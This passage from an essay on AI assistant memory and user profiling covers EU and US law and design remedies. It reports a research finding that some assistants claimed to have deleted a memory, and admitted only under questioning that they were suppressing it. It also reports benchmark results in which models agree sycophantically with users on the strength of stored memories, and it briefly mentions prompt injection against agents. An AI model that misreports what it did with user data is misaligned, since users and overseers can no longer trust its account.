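Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* described a leaked draft with specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. Companies would mostly have to let users turn addictive features off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and another on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

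Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves users to disable these features themselves. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people blamed the law. The Commission had considered having the features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to test ways to keep them there longer than they intended.

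She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not typical users. Her argument would be stronger if it relied instead on the fact that many people keep default settings, as most participants in the X experiment had.

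The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, criticises the proposal from the opposite side. It calls addictive design a "made-up category" with no clinical evidence, since social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. It adds that a rule about "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

The first objection applies more to the word "addictive" than to the switch. Someone who often watches longer than they meant to may want autoplay off without having a disorder. The second is harder to answer, because someone has to decide which features encourage too much use, and the Commission would be able to update the rules itself. The Commission's estimate that the whole proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year has the same weakness, because it includes the value of lost time, and someone has to decide which hours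 people didn't really want to spend.

Apple, Google and TikTok also dispute the need for a new law. They told the Commission that existing rules already address these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. A 2026 policy brief from the DSA Observatory, a University of Amsterdam research project, argues that the DSA's scope and enforcement are too limited to prevent them. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often forbids deceptive design, but says regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case while the practices spread. The new law would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some violations across the EU.

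### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Broken promises are the easiest cases. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared clients' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private.

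Unfairness is harder to prove because the FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A company that lets users turn off its memory feature will argue that they could have avoided the injury. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they run companion chatbots and use what people tell them. The FTC issued the order as part of a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

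About twenty U.S. states have general privacy laws. Most let residents opt out of profiling, but only when it is used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about credit, housing or jobs. Residents can usually opt out of targeted advertising as well, but the typical definition covers only advertising based on what they do on other companies' sites and apps. Ads that a chatbot chooses based on a user's past chats with it generally fall outside that definition.

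Some states have gone further on particular points:

| State | Rule | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| California | Residents can ask to see the inferences in a company's profile of them | 2020 |
| Washington | Companies need consent to use health information for more than the service a person requested, even if they inferred it from other data | 2024 |
| Utah | Mental-health chatbots may not use what a user types to choose advertisements for other products | May 2025 |
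| Maryland | Companies may collect only the data reasonably necessary for a product or service the person requested | October 2025 |
| New York | Businesses must disclose when an algorithm used a customer's personal data to set a price | November 2025 |
| California | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind known minors to take breaks | January 2026 |
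| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a customer more | October 2026 |

Washington's rule would apply to a retailer that guessed a customer was pregnant from her shopping. California's law is also clearer than the EU's about inferences, because its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences. The chatbot laws contain little about profiles. New York's and California's mainly require companies to respond to signs that a user may be suicidal and to remind users that they are talking to a machine.

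American companies can challenge state rules on feeds by arguing that ranking posts is constitutionally protected speech, an obstacle that European rules don't face. California restricts "addictive feeds" for minors, which it defines largely by whether the feed uses information about the user, so the state treats the profile as part of the danger. A federal appeals court let most of that law stand in September 2025. Three months later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws by itself, but it may discourage states from passing more.

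### What a lawful profiler may still do

The company behind Ruth's assistant could follow all the European rules now in force and still record that she feels guilty about her daughter, gives in when she is tired and hates to disappoint people. The GDPR doesn't treat these facts as sensitive data unless they reveal something about her health, although they would be more useful to a manipulator than her religion or ethnic origin, which it does treat as sensitive. Ruth can ask to see the entries and object to them, but she won't think to do so unless she suspects that they exist.

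The company is probably also allowed to use the guilt to get her running. This can count as manipulation under all four accounts, but the AI Act's ban requires significant harm, and a few more runs are unlikely to cause any. The law on unfair commercial practices might apply if the messages were also meant to keep her subscribed, but a regulator would have to prove that they distorted her decision.

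No European rule specifically requires an assistant to tell users when they are wrong. An assistant that takes a user's side in every quarrel because her profile suggests she dislikes criticism gives bad advice, but it breaks no law unless the consequences are much worse than those of ordinary bad advice. A music service may also legally spend ten years narrowing a listener's taste and then cite that taste as proof that it served the listener well. The law requires the service to have a legal basis for using the listener's data, and consent given at 16 and never withdrawn provides one.

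An American company has more freedom. In a state without its own privacy law, it may turn memory on without asking the user, keep his profile indefinitely, and use his question about a racing heart to choose the advertisements he sees months later, as long as it hasn't promised not to do any of this.

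## Which designs answer the objections, and what do they cost?

Researchers have proposed or built several ways for companies to protect users better than the law requires. Most of these designs make the assistant less useful or require more effort from the user, and a design that addresses one objection to profiling can strengthen another.

### Profiles that users can read and edit

If a profile is written in plain language, a user can find and delete a false entry such as "User has started drinking again." Using plain language need not make recommendations much less accurate. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which recommenders that described each user's tastes in ordinary sentences did about as well as those that used lists of numbers.

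Google's new memory summary for Gemini sorts what the assistant has gathered about a user into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit or delete the entries and view a history of changes. Google says the feature is for American adults with a paid plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the United States.

In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes telling Gemini that she had two cats, then telling it to remove this from its summary. Gemini could no longer report how many cats she had, but it retained a record that she had changed something about cats. This trace hardly matters for cats, but if she had deleted a pregnancy, it could have revealed the pregnancy to anyone who used her account.

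Bogen describes a worse failure in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. Her team at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, found that assistants sometimes said they had deleted a memory, and said only when questioned that they were suppressing it. A reader could not reproduce this with ChatGPT, but an assistant's account of its own memory is weak evidence either way.

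Deleting an entry also leaves the conversation it came from in place. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a user who wants Gemini to stop drawing on a past chat has to delete that chat. The summary that lets users inspect their profile also works only if they leave on a setting called Keep Activity. This setting lets Google keep more of what they say, train its models on their chats, and have people review some of them. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals.

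Users can also make a profile less accurate. Someone who means to exercise four times a week may leave "User exercises four times a week" in place because it is pleasant to read. Assistants tend to defer to entries like this. *PersistBench* includes questions where a stored memory can lead a model to agree with the user. When the memory recorded a claim to expertise, the 18 models tested did so on 92% of the questions on average, although the questions were chosen because models find them hard. A user who changes "has bought a few shares" to "experienced investor" may therefore get fewer warnings about a bad investment.

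If a profile recorded who wrote each entry and when, the assistant could treat "experienced investor" as the user's own claim. But if the assistant doubts what users write about themselves, editing their profiles gives them less control.

### Rewording a question before sending it

By the time a user edits a profile, the company already has the information. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that works before the user sends a message. Their models, trained to imitate ChatGPT's memory, predict what ChatGPT might save from the message. If that information would be sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a less personal wording, such as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" instead of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis."

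The researchers report that over 94% of the reworded questions prevented attribution to the user, a figure based on about 36 questions. GPT-4o compared each rewording with the original and picked the one that revealed less about the user's own actions. It picked the rewording 94.4% of the time for one version of the tool and every time for another. A rewording passed if it revealed less than the original, so it could still reveal a lot.

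To find out whether the rewordings were still useful, the researchers measured how close ChatGPT's answers to them were in meaning to its original answers. Two of the researchers also rated the rewordings and judged that 87% from one version of the tool and 91% from the other were still useful. They were rating their own tool, though, and one of their examples is less encouraging. A woman worried about diabetes had described her symptoms and a blood-test result. One version kept these details and removed the references to her. The other produced a question about whether a user could have diabetes, given their personal data and symptoms, but didn't include the symptoms themselves.

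The tool might also interrupt people constantly. When GPT-4o looked for personal data in the donors' 22,971 messages, it proposed rewordings for at least 12,784 of them, or 56%. Warning only about the most sensitive messages would reduce the interruptions. But OpenAI would still receive the reworded questions from the same account, and eight general questions about quitting cannabis would tell the company much the same thing as the original wording.

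### Asking people about their goals

A hundred evenings of records could not show whether the meal assistant's user likes delivery or is just too tired to cook. The assistant could find out by asking. Answering takes effort, but one answer can improve many later suggestions. If it costs the user $c$ in time and attention and makes each of the next $N$ suggestions better by $d$, asking is worthwhile when

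$$Nd > c$$

If a user values the attention needed to answer a question at 50 cents, and the answer makes each evening's suggestion 5 cents more valuable, the benefit matches the effort after ten evenings. By this reasoning, an assistant should ask about lasting goals, because the answers stay useful, but guess at tonight's mood.

Lazar and colleagues compare telling a system what you want to training a human assistant, who can follow an instruction at once, whereas a feed may need months of scrolling to learn the same thing. Experiments on ranking by stated preference suggest that giving instructions also partly answers the objection that behaviour is a misleading guide to what people want.

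Lazar and colleagues admit they have no easy solution to the effort involved, since many people prefer a feed that asks them nothing. An assistant could save effort by asking only when a person's behaviour conflicts with a goal, such as when someone saving for a flat orders delivery five nights in a row. But it would have to keep recording behaviour to notice the conflict, so the user would give up privacy to save effort.

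The company also chooses the questions. Most people would say yes to "Would you like help finding more shows you'll love?", and the company could use that answer to justify almost any feed.

### An agent that recommends for the user

Lazar and colleagues want to take recommendation away from the platforms. Each person would have an agent, a language model that can search and use other software on their behalf. It would keep an editable description of their goals and a record of what it had already shown them. It would then search blogs, news sites and social networks and combine the results into one feed. Someone who now opens X because researchers post their papers there could have the agent find those papers instead.

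Platforms learn what an article is like largely from who clicks on it, so they have a reason to record everyone's clicks. A language model can read the article instead, so Lazar and colleagues conclude that users or regulators could forbid the recording without making recommendations worse. The user could also ask the agent why it chose something and correct the goal behind the choice, although Lazar and colleagues concede that a model's stated reasons don't perfectly match how it reached its answer.

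The agent might need a fuller profile than any platform has now. The profile would combine what a video service records about someone's viewing with what a social network records about their friends, and add goals that the person had told neither. Lazar and colleagues accept that more accurate profiles increase the risk to privacy, and say that users themselves should tightly control these profiles.

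They also accept that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them. They call this risk serious but "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That seems too optimistic, because a manipulated feed can show its user bad posts, but a hijacked agent could send a stranger a detailed profile of that user.

The paper argues for building such agents but does not test one, so it does not show whether people would be happier with the results. The effects would also depend heavily on who ran the agents. Lazar and colleagues recognise that technology companies could use them to control people's lives in finer detail than platforms do, and a company that sold advertising would keep its existing motives while holding a fuller profile of each person.

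### Keeping the profile on the user's device

If the profile and the model that uses it both stay on the user's phone, contractors can't read the profile, the company's advertising system can't use it, and a bankrupt company can't sell it. This answers many of the surveillance objections. In July 2025 Lazar and colleagues thought consumer devices might be able to run that year's best models within two years. By then data centres will presumably be running better ones, so people who insist on local storage may have to accept a weaker assistant.

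One compromise is to keep the profile on the phone and send only the relevant parts to a larger model. The company then receives the man's worry about his heart each time it's relevant, but doesn't have to keep it. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, to erase a request's data after answering it, and lets outside researchers inspect the software to check that it does.

Local storage does little to prevent manipulation. A program on Ruth's phone could learn just as easily as one in a data centre that guilt gets her running, and regulators would have no central records to examine. The phone may also be the wrong place for the profile if its owner most needs to hide things from someone who lives in the same house and knows the passcode.

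An assistant that stores its memory locally can still disclose information to the wrong person. For example, a phone could tell a visitor about its owner's debts even if the data never reached a server. *MemArena* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for on-device memory assistants, points out that such an assistant must consider who is speaking to it, whom the information concerns and whether sharing it is appropriate in the situation.

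Companies can also learn from data that stays on people's phones. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of a model on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting adjustments, which the company combines into a shared model. Lazar and colleagues object that such methods can hide individual records but still leave the company with the power that comes from knowing about everyone.

### Forgetting on a schedule

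Viktor Mayer-Schönberger proposed in *Delete* (2009) that people should set an expiry date whenever they save digital information. Expiry limits what a company can infer by combining harmless facts. It would also stop a music service from choosing songs for a 26-year-old based on what they played at 16.

Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user changes this to 3 months, 36 months or never. Users can also start a temporary chat, which Google keeps for 72 hours and doesn't use for personalisation. If a user deletes an email or photograph from a connected app, Gemini may go on using what it learned from the item for days.

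Some research systems forget gradually. MemoryBank, the design based on Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, gives each memory a strength of

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

where $t$ is the time since the memory last came up. $S$ starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the memory comes up again, so frequent topics fade more slowly.

Suppose the system measures time in months. Ruth mentions once, in January, that she is saving for a flat. By June the strength of that memory is $e^{-5}$, or less than 1%. She also mentions ordering delivery every week. After twenty repetitions $S$ is 21, and a week after the latest one the strength is still about 99%. The system has lost the goal that might have led it to question the habit. If memories faded more slowly, the goal would last longer, but it would still fade before the habit, because people mention their habits more often than their long-term plans.

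A designer can avoid this by letting records of behaviour expire while keeping the goals a person has stated. Google's rules come close, since Gemini keeps the instructions people ask it to save until they delete them. But a goal that never expires can outlast the person's commitment to it, as the young Russian's document was meant to do. The assistant could ask each year whether the person still has the goal, much as proposals for renewed consent would have it ask about memory as a whole. Some facts, such as a peanut allergy, should not expire.

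### Matching memories to tasks

An assistant could also remember the man's racing heart but use it only where it belongs, in the marathon plan, for example, but not in the budget. This would apply contextual integrity, which current models are not good at.

A benchmark called CIMemories gives a model an invented person's profile and a task, such as applying for a bank loan. Labels mark which facts would be inappropriate to share in each task, such as medical history in the loan application (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026). Violation rates for leading models reached 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). The benchmark's creators found that GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts over one task and 9.6% over forty, and someone who uses an assistant for years will give it thousands of tasks. Training a model to be more helpful can increase these violations.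 *Privacy Collapse* gives the example of a model that volunteers an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

PersistBench tests what models say to the users themselves. On 200 of its questions, a good answer would ignore memories from another part of the user's life. The median model failed on 53% of these questions. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers had searched for questions that would make models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted it as failed if any of the three answers was bad. If every answer had the same independent chance of failing, a 53% failure rate would mean that about 22% of individual answers were bad.

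The researchers then tried filtering the memories before the model saw them. One filter turned each memory and question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and passed on only the memories similar enough to the question. Another used a second model to choose which memories to pass on. The table shows average failure rates.

| Which memories reached the model | Used an irrelevant memory | Agreed when it shouldn't | Missed a useful memory |
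|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 88% | 20% |
| Only those very similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Those a second model chose | 31% | Almost unchanged | 27% |

The strict similarity filter solved the problem by more or less switching memory off. It selects memories by how closely they resemble the request, so it can miss relevant ones. A peanut allergy matters to someone planning a picnic, for example, although a sentence about the allergy has little in common with one about the picnic. The second model could judge relevance better but barely reduced sycophancy, probably because a user's opinion of a tax is relevant to a question about that tax. The assistant has to receive the opinion without treating it as evidence. The most successful written instructions in the study told models to do this and to separate directly relevant memories from loosely related ones. They gave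 a better balance than instructions to ignore memories unless strictly necessary.

Fixed compartments, such as project memory, are simpler but cruder. If the assistant files the racing heart under health, it will not use that information in a budget. It may not use it in the marathon plan either, if the plan belongs to a project called "running".

### Moving a profile to another company

People who leave an assistant lose what it has learned about them. Bogen thinks companies want this because language models are otherwise fairly interchangeable, and memory gives users a reason to stay. If users could take their profile with them, leaving would be a real option, and their consent to staying would be stronger.

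In March 2026 Google introduced a tool for importing memories into Gemini. The user copies a prompt from Google into their old assistant, which summarizes what it knows about them. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini. They can also upload their whole chat history as a file, as Google's *Make the switch* explains.

Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that the summary contains more of what a system inferred a person meant than of what the person said. In Google's demonstration, the summary is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log", and the old assistant compiled it from remarks made over months of chats. If one entry mistakenly says that the user has started drinking again, Gemini receives the entry without the conversation that would show where it came from. The summary may also be incomplete. Ellis found that Gemini gives inconsistent and sometimes incomplete answers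 when asked what it remembers, and the import tool relies on asking another assistant much the same question.

Uploading the full history preserves the evidence but gives the new company far more information. Google stores imported chats with the user's other Gemini activity and may use them to train its models if Keep Activity is on. The old company also keeps its copy unless the user deletes it, so someone who switches assistants three times could leave four companies with a record of what they said about their marriage.

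European law gives people a right to move their data between services, but regulators' 2017 guidance limits it to what a person provided and what a service recorded about their activity, excluding the service's inferences. Google's summary import goes further than the law requires because it moves those inferences, which are the part of the profile most likely to be wrong. A user who wanted a fresh start could carry over only their own instructions and goals and let the new assistant learn the rest.

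### How many people use the controls?

Readable profiles, rewording tools and imports help only people who use them. Lazar and colleagues report that a small minority of users typically use the controls on existing feeds. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that only 0.23% of the advertisements shown went to people who had opted out through AdChoices, the American advertising industry's own scheme.

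Controls inside a conversation may work better. A user can ask ChatGPT to remember or change something with one sentence in a chat that is already open, and 25 of the 80 people who donated their records had done so at least once.

Low use of a setting doesn't prove that people are content with the default. In 2021 Apple began making iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and by most estimates at least half of those asked refused. Many of them had probably never looked for the setting that already limited tracking.

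Defaults matter more than a good settings page because they protect even users who don't know about them. An 18-month expiry on saved conversations and a rule that keeps health information out of budgeting advice both work this way. But defaults also apply to people who would have chosen differently. Someone who treasured three years of conversations with an assistant might learn about the expiry only after the first half had been deleted.
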